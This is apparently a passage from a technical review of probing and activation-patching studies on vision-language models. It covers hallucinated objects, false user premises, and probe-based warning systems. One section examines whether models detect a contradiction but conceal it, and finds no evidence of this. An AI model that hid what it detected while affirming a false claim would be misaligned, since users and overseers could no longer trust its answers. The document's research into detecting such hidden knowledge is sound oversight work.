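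Hong and Quan gave each of the hidden states for 1,000 real pictures its own random label, and the probe's mean accuracy in three models was between 0.478 and 0.486. They conclude that a probe can't separate hidden states into just any two groups. But no probe can predict independent random labels on new examples better than chance, so accuracy had to be near 0.5 unless the procedure contained an error. This control doesn't measure the probe's capacity to memorise, and it can't show whether the distinction between real and black pictures is trivial.

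Training a probe on shuffled labels also shows how high it can score by chance. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrains each probe 1,000 times on shuffled labels and marks real scores above the 95th percentile of the shuffled-label scores. Its probes use vision encoders, not the hidden states of a language model. Some false positives are still likely when many layers are tested. If 32 layers contain no relevant information, one or two of them will exceed the threshold on average.

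The way researchers split the data can matter even more. Suppose a dataset contains 20 photographs of a living room with a lamp and 20 of another living room without one. A random split puts photographs of both rooms in the training and test sets. The probe can then recognise each room by its wallpaper and score 100% without detecting the lamp, but its accuracy would fall to chance in a third room. A *grouped split* prevents this *leakage* by putting all photographs of a room in the same set. Researchers can also group by object. If the training data contain no questions about lamps, the probe can't have learned how often lamps are absent.

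When the data consist of pairs with opposite labels, leakage between the training and test data lowers the score. This may explain why Hong and Quan's probe for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision had an accuracy of 0.19 at the start of the network. Guessing between two equally common classes would give 0.5, although they describe 0.19 as chance. Llama is a cross-attention model, so before its first cross-attention layer, the last text token has the same hidden state for the real picture and the black one. If one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a probe that has memorised the first label will get the second one wrong. With five random folds, perfect memorisation would give an accuracy of about 0.1. The accuracy reaches 1.00 by layer 4, after information from the picture has arrived, so the problem doesn't affect the main result.

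### A checklist of controls

For a study of claimed objects, these are the main controls and some of the studies that ran them:

| Possible cue or error | Control | Studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question or name of the object | Ask the same question about pictures with and without the object | Guo and colleagues; Theodoridis and colleagues |
| Wording of the answer | Train a classifier on the answer's words alone | Ben-Levi and colleagues |
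| Information in the question | Train a classifier on the question without the picture | Xu and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues, with CLIP |
| The model's own answer | Compare cases with similar answers, or use the answer as a baseline | *CLOSE*; *Encoded but Disconnected* |
| Unusual or edited pictures | Test on other kinds of pictures | Zhou; Hong and Quan, with noise |
| Position and repetition | Balance both across real and hallucinated objects | Zohrabi and colleagues |
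| Memorised scenes | Keep related pictures on the same side of the split | Guo and colleagues; Zhou; Xu and colleagues, for hidden shapes |
| Memorised objects or attributes | Test on classes or values not used in training | Hua and colleagues; Veikherman and colleagues |
| Errors in the procedure | Shuffle the labels and retrain | Guo and colleagues; Hong and Quan |
| Layers chosen to suit the test | Choose layers on separate data | Mann and colleagues; *Encoded but Disconnected* |

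## Does a readable signal mean that the model knows the claim is false?

Suppose a probe detects that the room has no lamp while the model describes the lamp as white. It is tempting to conclude that the model knows the claim is false and agrees anyway. That conclusion combines three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Meaning in the lamp case | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
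| Presence | Hidden states differ between rooms with and without a lamp | A probe that works on new pictures and passes the controls for other cues |
| Use | This difference affects the answer | An intervention on the hidden states that changes the answer |
| Unstated verdict | The model has worked out that the user is wrong but answers as if the user were right | A state that behaves like a judgement and can produce a rejection |

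A successful probe is evidence only that the hidden states contain information about whether the claimed object is in the image. Even if the probe passes every control for other cues, later layers may never use that information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out.

A probe can read information that the model's architecture prevents it from using. The output layer uses only the hidden state at the last position, so the final hidden states at the image tokens cannot affect the answer. Li and colleagues probed such states when they tested LLaVA's image tokens for covered dogs at layer 32, its final layer. The same information at layer 16 could have affected the answer, but only an intervention can show whether it did.

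The probe's weights also don't show whether the model knows the claim is false. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for true and false statements in the text-only model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to split hidden states into many separate features, then ranks the features by how much they matter to the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

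### Swapping hidden states between runs

The usual intervention is *activation patching*, which replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the corresponding state from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of the swap matters. Copying states from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one shows which states are sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying in the opposite direction shows which states are necessary for it.

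A simpler intervention replaces hidden states with an average. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) tested this on four VLMs that answer questions about diagrams, replacing the states at the positions where probes are most accurate. All four models then answered questions about the colour and shape of nodes and the colour of edges less accurately, so models sometimes depend on the states that a probe can read. But averaging also erases the other information at those positions, so the drop doesn't prove that the model used the direction the probe found.

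*Encoded but Disconnected* uses patching to test whether the right answers that the logit lens finds in the middle layers affect the output. Each trial takes a POPE question that the model got wrong and replaces the hidden state at one layer and one position with the hidden state from a different question that the model got right. The position is the start of the sequence, the last image token or the last text token. No combination of layer and position corrected any of 50 wrong answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B or any of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and none corrected more than 1 of 50 in InternVL3-8B. With samples this small, the true correction rates could still be as high as 7% to 11%.

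Swapping the outputs of single attention heads also changed almost nothing in LLaVA and Qwen. The paper reports 12,600 such runs for Qwen, although the layers, positions, heads and pairs it lists multiply to about 100,000. In InternVL3, however, swapping the output of one head in layer 20 corrected 13 of 50 answers, and 16 of 50 in a second sample. Part of this effect may come from disturbing the head rather than from the donor's output, since random noise of the same size corrected 7 of 50 answers and zeros corrected 5. The head also directs 96% of its attention to its own position and only 0.3% to the image tokens, so it doesn't seem to be a channel for visual evidence.

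The paper concludes that the right answer, though readable in the middle layers, has no causal role in the model's final answer. However, its choice of donors makes the test almost incapable of detecting such a role. Each donor question must have a different true answer from the question the model got wrong, so that a success can't come from copying the donor's answer. But these are yes-or-no questions. If the model wrongly says that a room contains a lamp, the right answer is "no", so the donor must be a question to which the model correctly answered "yes". The swap then replaces one state that led to "yes" with another, and the answer should stay the same even if the swapped position controls it completely.

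Donors with the answer "no" would create the opposite problem, because their "no" alone could correct the error. A more informative test would be to remove the middle-layer signal on questions that the model answers correctly and check whether the model starts making mistakes.

### Visual evidence is spread over many positions

The effect of a picture is also hard to detect at a single position. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested this in nine models with 100 of their recoloured objects. They ran each model on a picture such as the blue banana, inserted hidden states from its run on an ordinary yellow banana, and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". They inserted the states near the layer where the logit lens begins to favour the picture's colour.

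| Hidden states replaced | Answers that changed to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0–1% |
| All text tokens | 0–2% |
| All image tokens | 51–84% |
| All tokens | 60–84% |

Replacing a single image token leaves hundreds that still come from the blue banana. If the last token is replaced instead, later layers can collect the colour from the image tokens again. A swap at either position can therefore change nothing even if the visual signal strongly affects the answer. This is a second reason why the zeros in *Encoded but Disconnected* don't show that the signal has no effect.

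The last row of the table adds little information. When every hidden state at a layer is replaced with the one from the yellow-banana run, the remaining layers repeat that run's computation, so the first word of the answer should be the same whichever layer is chosen. The contrast between image and text tokens is more informative. Image tokens alone produced at least 97% of the full effect in seven of the nine models, but only 81% in the smaller InternVL2 and 70% in the smaller Qwen2-VL.

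The text tokens had almost no effect, but they may still hold visual information. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this by giving the models an image of uniform noise while taking the text tokens' hidden states at every layer from a run with the real picture. The models recovered the right answer. Text tokens therefore seem to be a secondary source of visual information that matters little as long as the image tokens are intact. Similarly, a signal at the word "lamp" could be usable even if swapping only that word's hidden states has no effect.

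The effect of a position also depends on depth. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) used recoloured objects from the same dataset, but kept the picture fixed and changed the question. It asked what colour a strawberry is either "here" or "usually", and swapped the last token's hidden state between the two runs in both directions. In all five models, most of the effect built up in a range of layers that starts at 52% to 76% of the network's depth, and swaps in both directions eventually changed more than half of the answers.

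Nooralahzadeh and colleagues made many of their swaps in earlier layers, where the last token may not yet contain the answer. The two experiments also swap different information, because the last token in Lietzow and colleagues' runs carries the question as well as the colour. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) finds a similar pattern for questions about relative position. When two objects switch positions in the picture, restoring the image tokens does the most to recover the right answer, but in late layers restoring the last token is enough. In the lamp case, researchers should therefore test the image tokens in the earlier layers and the last prompt token in the later ones.

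### Breaking a right answer and repairing a wrong one

The blue-banana swaps show that a model needs the image tokens to answer "blue". They don't show that better image tokens would correct a model that answers "yellow", because in those failures the tokens already come from a picture of a blue banana.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took every donor state in their 900 swaps from an ordinary picture. A picture of a yellow banana provides no evidence for the answer "blue", so the choice of donor explains why no swap changed an answer from the usual colour to the picture's colour. They, however, interpret this result as evidence that the layer's effect runs in only one direction. When they pushed hidden states towards those for recoloured pictures, accuracy rose by at most 3.8 percentage points.

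In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) tried to switch LLaVA-1.5 from accepting false claims to rejecting them. Thube took hidden states from runs in which the model rejected an absurd statement about a picture and inserted them into runs in which it accepted one. About 23% of the swaps produced a rejection. However, the inserted states all came from runs that ended in a rejection, so the swaps may only have transferred that answer. The study also attributes the largest effects to cross-attention layers, which LLaVA-1.5 doesn't have, so it is unclear what the swaps changed.

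The experiment closest to the lamp case used POPE's adversarial questions. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) covered the image tokens of five models with noise. They then restored the original output of one attention or feed-forward step at a time and measured how far each restoration moved the model's scores towards the right answer.

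Restoring a whole group of steps together had, on average, only 32% of the combined effect of restoring each step individually. Liu and colleagues conclude that the steps carry overlapping information. If so, removing one step would change little because the others would make up for it, and single swaps would again understate the role of the visual signal. But some of the shortfall may arise because the calculation adds up the sizes of the individual effects, whereas effects in opposite directions cancel when researchers restore the steps together.

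Liu and colleagues also identified steps that helped models reject absent objects. On false confirmations, restoring the same steps pushed the answer towards the wrong "yes" on average. The restored outputs come from the run in which the model said "yes", so restoring any influential part of that run will usually move the scores back towards "yes". The picture may also have misled the model, for example because it contained a look-alike, but we can't tell from this result whether the hidden states held good evidence that the object was absent.

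### Information can be readable without effect, and effective without being readable

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes and patching at the same positions in a much simpler model. They trained a vision transformer, the type of network that many VLMs use as an encoder, to count black shapes on an empty background, with 1 to 10 shapes per image. The model has 12 layers and no language part. It computes its answer from the CLS token, an extra token that gathers information from the image patches. After training, it counted the shapes correctly in every test image.

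Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the total count from a patch that contains a shape or from the CLS token. They also swapped these tokens between images with different counts:

| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does swapping the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Patch with a shape | Last | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
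| CLS token | Middle | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token | Last | Yes | Yes |

The first row is the most surprising. For example, when one image showed a square and a rectangle and another showed only the square, copying the square's hidden state from the first image into the second changed the model's count from 1 to 2. The square's token must therefore have carried some information about the rest of the image, even though a probe could barely read the count from it. That information was incomplete, because in images with three or four shapes, swapping tokens in the middle layers often failed to produce the full count.

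In the last layers, a probe can read the count from the patches, but the CLS token apparently no longer takes information from them. In the middle layers, a probe can already read the count from the CLS token, but later layers keep adding information from the patches, which can overwrite whatever the swap inserted.

The evidence that unreadable information can affect the answer is weaker than the evidence that readable information can fail to affect it. The dataset has 1,000 images, 750 of them for training. If each probe used one token per image, it had fewer training examples than the 768 entries in a hidden state, and a larger training set might have revealed a clearer count. Huang and Chang checked the patching patterns on only 20 pairs of images, all with very simple shapes.

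Still, if a user mentions a lamp that isn't in the image, a probe could detect its absence at tokens the model no longer uses. Or the probe could fail at the word "lamp" even though the hidden state there helps determine the answer. We can't identify either problem by comparing probe accuracy across layers.

### Evidence for an unstated verdict

A signal may affect the answer without amounting to a belief that the user is wrong. A weak lamp signal, for example, could just make the model slightly less likely to say "yes". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. In the lamp case, the state would have to match the pictures, represent "there is a lamp" and "there is no lamp" as opposites, work the same way for dogs and magazines, and influence what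 the model does. Accuracy and coherence aren't enough on their own, because many internal structures may satisfy them by accident.

Hong and Quan say a model has "split beliefs" when a probe detects that a picture is black and the model's output probabilities depend on the picture, yet the model still invents an answer about it. In 80% of these cases, the response contained no sign that the picture was blank. But the missing content alone can change the output probabilities, so these conditions don't establish that the model has concluded the picture is blank.

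Eldagla and ElShafei test most directly whether a model knows a claim is false without saying so. They gave four VLMs chest X-rays together with reports that were sometimes wrong. A wrong report resembles a user's false claim, although it is a supplied document and its errors concern medical findings. They contrast *concealment*, in which the model detects the contradiction but doesn't report it, with *uncertainty*, in which the model never resolves the conflict.

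They paired 738 X-rays with their true reports, then gave the 257 normal X-rays abnormal reports and the 481 abnormal X-rays normal ones. A further test matched 234 abnormal X-rays with the most similar normal report. The models had to state whether the visual evidence supports the report, contradicts it or is inconclusive. No model ever chose "contradicts" for a mismatched report. The ranges cover the three kinds of mismatch, and the last column shows how well a linear probe on the last token separated matched from mismatched pairs:

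| Model | "Supports" | "Contradicts" | "Inconclusive" | No valid answer | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21–39% | 0% | 0% | 61–79% | 0.650 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49–74% | 0% | 0% | 26–51% | 0.647 |
| InternVL2-8B | 79–99% | 0% | 0.4–15% | 0–6% | 0.638 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99–100% | 0% | 0–0.8% | 0% | 0.654 |

As a control, Eldagla and ElShafei used BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, to measure the similarity between each X-ray and report. In the control for InternVL2, this similarity score had an AUROC of 0.595, compared with 0.638 for the probe. The probe's AUROC varied by 0.031 between parts of the data, so its advantage of 0.043 is small.

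They then looked for a concealed answer in InternVL2 in two ways. First, they computed the average difference between hidden states for mismatched and matched pairs and added it to the hidden states at increasing strengths. The share of "supports" answers fell from 89.8% to 83.1% and "inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9%, but "contradicts" stayed at 0%. These percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 59 pairs, in which case only five more answers would have become "inconclusive". Second, they removed the "inconclusive" option. The model then chose "contradicts" for 3.0% of the normal X-rays with abnormal reports, 1.3% of the correct pairs and none of the other mismatches.

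Eldagla and ElShafei conclude that the mismatch registers as uncertainty rather than as a hidden contradiction. As further evidence, they cite slightly lower attention from the text to the image when the report is wrong. They also swapped image tokens between matched and mismatched runs, which changed the readout of the mismatch by at most 0.015.

The probe may not detect a mismatch at all, however. Among the matched pairs, 257 of 738 reports are normal, or 35%. Among the mismatched pairs, 481 of 738 are normal, or 65%. A probe that reads only whether the report is normal would therefore have an AUROC of

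0.5 + (0.65 − 0.35) / 2 = 0.65

All four probes score between 0.638 and 0.654. They could have reached these scores without any information from the X-rays, and the study has no text-only control to rule this out. The comparison with BiomedCLIP doesn't rule it out either, because its similarity score doesn't measure how well the report alone predicts the label. Using equal numbers of normal and abnormal X-rays would solve the problem.

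The same imbalance affects the steering test. The average difference between mismatched and matched pairs includes the difference between normal and abnormal reports, so strengthening it may have made the report look more normal instead of more wrong. The test also used late layers (25 to 31). When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered the same model towards the picture's colour, they gained up to 3.8 points at layer 3 but at most 0.3 at layer 26. Failing to elicit a contradiction by steering late layers is therefore weak evidence that there was none to elicit.

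The forced choice is more convincing, because a model that had detected a contradiction without reporting it should choose "contradicts" more often once it can't answer "inconclusive". But the result would be the same if InternVL2 couldn't read the X-rays. Eldagla and ElShafei acknowledge that they didn't test this, which they could do by asking the model whether each X-ray is normal without showing it a report. There is also little evidence that the models were uncertain. Qwen2-VL almost never answered "inconclusive", and the spread of InternVL2's output probabilities couldn't be used to tell matched from mismatched pairs.

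The study therefore provides no evidence that the model notices the contradiction and conceals it, but it doesn't establish whether the model is uncertain or unable to see the mismatch. Everyday objects would make a fairer test. Researchers could first confirm that a model recognises lamps when no one makes a claim about them, then present the same rooms with a false claim about a lamp and repeat the steering and forced-choice tests. If the model still never rejected the claim, they could at least rule out an inability to recognise lamps.

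## Can such a probe warn of a false confirmation in practice?

A warning system can be useful even if it doesn't establish what the model's hidden states represent. It only needs a signal that is usually high when the model confirms something the picture doesn't show. A linear probe can supply this signal with very few errors on pictures similar to those it was trained on. On other pictures it raises many false alarms, which can easily outnumber the correct ones when most users' claims are true.

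### What a warning system needs

The probe would run alongside the model. When a user asks "What colour is the lamp beside the sofa?", the software finds the claimed object in the question, copies the hidden state at "lamp" and computes the probe's score. If the score indicates that the lamp is absent but the model answers as if it were present, the software can warn the user or make the model answer again. The probe only computes a weighted sum, so it adds almost no computation.

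The operator needs access to the model's activations, which requires an open model or the developer's cooperation. Each model also needs its own labelled training set, because a probe's weights fit only that model's hidden states. *HALP* (2026), which predicts hallucinations before the model writes anything, uses 10,000 labelled examples from POPE and five other benchmarks, though its probes are small neural networks rather than linear. Guo and colleagues trained on 20,000 pairs of photographs. Their software for finding the claimed object picked out the right words in all 240 questions checked, but these questions followed fixed templates, unlike most users' messages.

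### Sending doubtful answers back for review

Guo and colleagues built a system very close to what the lamp case requires. Their probe reads the router's probabilities at the object's name before the model answers. If the probe predicts that the object is absent, the system gives the model the question again, with an instruction to check whether the object is in the image and to say so if it isn't. Otherwise, the system keeps the original answer.

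The method doesn't need a router. On new scenes from the main dataset, GQA-Inpaint, a linear probe on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's hidden state averaged across layers had an AUROC of 0.9979, almost the same as the routing probe. A probe on the object's name before the first layer scored exactly 0.5, so the name alone didn't predict whether the object was in the image.

They tested the full system on 120 pairs from this dataset, with five sampled answers per image. Without review, Qwen gave a wrong answer about the missing object in 377 of 600 cases. The probe missed only one of the 120 images without the object, so it flagged at least 372 of the 377 wrong answers, or 98.7%. It also flagged two of the 120 images that did contain the object. This is the closest any result comes to measuring accuracy on false confirmations in the lamp case. But half of these pairs came from the data used to set the threshold,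 and traces of image editing may have helped the probe here too.

On the second dataset, OBER, where the probe raised many false alarms, it again missed only one image without the object. The AUROC of the probe for Gemma-4-26B-A4B dropped from 0.9956 to 0.7781, much like Qwen's. The table gives Qwen's accuracy with and without review:

| Dataset | Object | No review | Review every answer | Review flagged answers |
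|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-Inpaint | Absent | 37.2% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| GQA-Inpaint | Present | 96.3% | 89.3% | 95.5% |
| OBER | Absent | 66.8% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| OBER | Present | 100.0% | 94.8% | 95.3% |

Review corrects most of the false confirmations, but it also makes the model reject some objects that are there. Of the 405 correct answers on images that the probe wrongly flagged, review made 32 wrong. A milder instruction to look at the image carefully made only 4 wrong, but it barely helped on GQA-Inpaint, where accuracy on absent objects rose only to 39.0%.

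Using the probe to select images for review protects correct answers and takes less work than reviewing every image. The probe flagged 50.4% of the GQA-Inpaint images and 83.9% of the OBER images. Guo and colleagues counted the extra calls for these reviews but did not measure the added time or energy.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Half of the images in these tests lack the object, whereas users probably ask about missing objects much less often. Suppose 5% of the claims that a model affirms are false, and a probe flags 70% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 affirmed claims, it would flag 35 of the 50 false ones and 95 of the 950 true ones, so only 35 of its 130 alarms (27%) would be correct.

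If 20% of the affirmed claims are false, the same probe flags 140 of 200 false claims and 80 of 800 true ones, so 64% of its alarms are right. In general, with a share π of false claims, a catch rate t and a false-alarm rate f, the share of correct alarms is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The next table applies this formula to the Qwen routing probe, assuming that the probe's rates for all images also hold for the claims the model affirms. The rates in the last row are averages over 200 random splits of the OBER pairs. For each split, Guo and colleagues chose a new threshold on one half of the pairs and tested it on the other.

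| Probe | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Correct alarms if 5% of claims are false | Correct alarms if 20% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 10% | 27% | 64% |
| Qwen, GQA-Inpaint test set | 99.0% | 1.9% | 73% | 93% |
| Qwen, OBER, original threshold | 99.1% | 68.7% | 7% | 27% |
| Qwen, OBER, new threshold | 94.9% | 39.4% | 11% | 38% |

A probe that looks nearly perfect on familiar scenes could be wrong in 93% of its alarms on a different set of photographs. A new threshold helps only a little, because the scores for present and absent objects overlap too much.

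The base rate also determines whether review is worthwhile. If only 5% of the questions were about a missing object, the accuracies in the review table imply that reviewing every GQA-Inpaint answer would lower Qwen's overall accuracy from 93.4% to 89.0%, while reviewing only flagged answers would raise it to 94.9%. On OBER, even reviewing only flagged answers would lower accuracy, from 98.3% to 95.3%. The reported gains of 22 and 12 percentage points come from test sets in which half the objects are missing.

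When a model rarely names absent objects, a larger share of a probe's alarms can be false. In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, 28.2% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B asserted in its captions were absent from the image, compared with 5.7% to 8.9% for four newer models. At a 10% false-alarm rate, a probe on a middle layer caught 49% of the absent objects for LLaVA and 63% to 75% for the newer models. These figures imply that 66% of the probe's alarms would be right for LLaVA, but only 31% to 38% for the newer models.

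### Asking the model again

A much simpler check, which requires no activations or labelled data, is to ask the model "Is there a lamp in this image?" in a fresh conversation. *PVFH-Bench* reports accuracies of 77.8% for direct questions about absent look-alikes and 43.5% for questions that presupposed them, which allow a rough estimate of how well the check would work. Even if the two sets of errors overlap as much as possible, the model answers the direct question correctly for at least 61% of the false premises it accepted. When asked directly, it wrongly denies only 2.6% of visible objects. If 5% of affirmed claims were false, at least 55% of the check's warnings would be correct, about twice the share for the invented probe.

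*CLOSE* measures what a probe adds to such a question. When the model first names an object in the caption it is writing, the system asks it separately whether that object is in the image and records the probability of "yes". The system also applies a linear scorer to the hidden state at the object's name. It ranks both results among those of earlier objects and combines the ranks, weighting the question 70% and the scorer 30%. If the combined risk is among the highest, the system deletes the object's name and makes the model continue without it.

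The scorer needs no human labels for training. Instead, it starts from four signs of a hallucination:

- the hidden state changes little when a grey image replaces the picture;
- the hidden state is unlike those for earlier objects;
- the text has drifted away from the directions that dominate the image tokens;
- the logit lens shows an uncertain choice of word in a late layer.

The system adds up the ranks for these signs, provisionally labels the riskiest 12.5% of objects as hallucinated and the safest 50% as real, and trains a logistic regression on them. It then repeats the training ten times with labels that rely mostly on the scorer's own output. With 100 to 200 unlabelled images, the result reaches 90% to 94% of the AUROC of a probe trained on true labels. The scorer works best at a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.6. The researchers used labelled images to choose the exact layers,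 but using any layer in that range lowers the combined system's AUROC by at most 0.004.

Asking the model again whether the object is in the image is a strong way to detect false confirmations. The four models in *CLOSE* had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 on this question during development, and adding the scorer raised them by only 0.005 to 0.023 overall. The scorer helps most among objects to which the model gives similar probabilities of "yes". These include absent objects that the model confirms a second time, which asking again can't catch.

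In a test on 500 COCO images, the original LLaVA captions contained 1,232 real and 431 hallucinated objects. With the system set to refuse about 20% of objects, the results were:

| Check | Hallucinated objects left | Real objects lost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scorer alone | 223 | 90 |
| Question alone | 210 | 76 |
| Both | 183 | 50 |

The combination took 18% more time than writing the original captions. The system's threshold is a quota, so it refuses about the same share of objects no matter how many are hallucinated. If a model hallucinates 6% of its objects, a 20% quota would make at least 70% of the refusals wrong.

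Asking the question in a fresh conversation also matters. When it followed the caption written so far, the models confirmed a larger share of hallucinated objects, by 5.8 to 9.5 percentage points. They answered "yes" for 14% to 24% of the hallucinations they had denied when shown only the image. A user's claim might have a similar or stronger effect, so the second question should leave it out.

### From captions to objects that a user names

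A detector trained on captions may not work on a user's claims. *CLOSE* cannot check many of them, because it runs only when the model writes an object's name. If the model answers "White" to the question about the lamp, *CLOSE* has no name to check. For the same reason, it changed none of the answers to 8,910 POPE questions. A modified version could check the name in the user's question instead, but the scorer was trained on names in the model's own text, and its accuracy on names in the question is unknown.

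Captions also contain cues that short questions lack. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, compared five detectors that use a model's internal signals with one that uses only a word's position in the caption. Across six models, position alone had a mean AUROC of 0.797, while the five detectors scored between 0.732 and 0.813. When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, hallucinated objects moved towards the start of the caption, and two attention-based detectors fell almost to chance. Such detectors would lose their main cue on short questions.

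Probes on hidden states seem less dependent on position. When *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* compared real and hallucinated objects at matched positions, a hidden-state probe still had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89. It is therefore plausible that such a probe would also work on objects that a user names, but the comparison used captions, not users' questions. A change of source can matter, since Lee and colleagues' text-only probe fell to chance when they moved it from prepared text to a model's own answers. *VIB-Probe* (2026) tests a detector trained on POPE questions on text that the model generates freely. A detector trained on captions would need the reverse test, on questions with false premises, and no such result seems to exist.

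A warning would also be a mistake when a user or model mentions an object without claiming that it is in the image. If a user asks "Would a lamp fit beside the sofa?" or a model answers "There is no lamp", a probe that detects the lamp's absence is correct, but there is no false claim to warn about.

*Not Every Mention Is a Claim* tested how detectors handle mentions that do not assert an object is present, using 25,497 labelled objects from captions. Twelve detectors flagged 14% to 80% of these mentions, compared with 10% of the mentions of objects that were present. Probes trained on hidden states did badly on hedges such as "possibly a bird" and on objects that appear only in a picture or logo. With such mentions included at their natural frequency, only 26% to 33% of the middle-layer probe's alarms would be correct for the four newer models.

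More training examples can reduce these false alarms, but they can also make the probe miss more hallucinations. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding all available examples lowered the share of non-claims flagged from 60% to 7% and the share of hallucinations caught from 69% to 57%. The alternative is to filter the text before using the probe's score. A filter based on a text-only model removed 62% to 69% of the non-claims, but also 2% to 4% of the newer models' real hallucinations. For a user's claim, the filter would have to check both the question and the answer, and issue a warning only if the answer treats the object as present.

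### Larger models, longer conversations and insistent users

None of these systems has been tested on the largest commercial models. The developers of those models could train probes on them, but outsiders can't read the activations. An outsider could instead give the picture and the finished answer to an open model and probe that model, as the two SHROOM-Visions detectors do. The probe would then measure what the open model encodes, and it would miss the lamp's absence whenever that model doesn't encode the picture well enough. Asking the closed model a second question in a fresh conversation is a more direct check.

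The experiments pair one picture with one question or caption, whereas in a long conversation a user may mention the lamp twenty messages after sending the photograph. This doesn't affect a lamp probe on image tokens that precede the text. But the hidden state at the latest mention of "lamp" also depends on the model's earlier answers, which may already have described the lamp, so a threshold chosen for single questions could be wrong there.

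It is also unknown whether a probe at the word "lamp" would still detect that the lamp is absent after the user has insisted three times that it is there. Repeated assertions may change the hidden states at the user's words and at the start of the answer. The caption test in *CLOSE* shows that earlier text can turn a correct "no" into a "yes", but the test measured only the model's answers.
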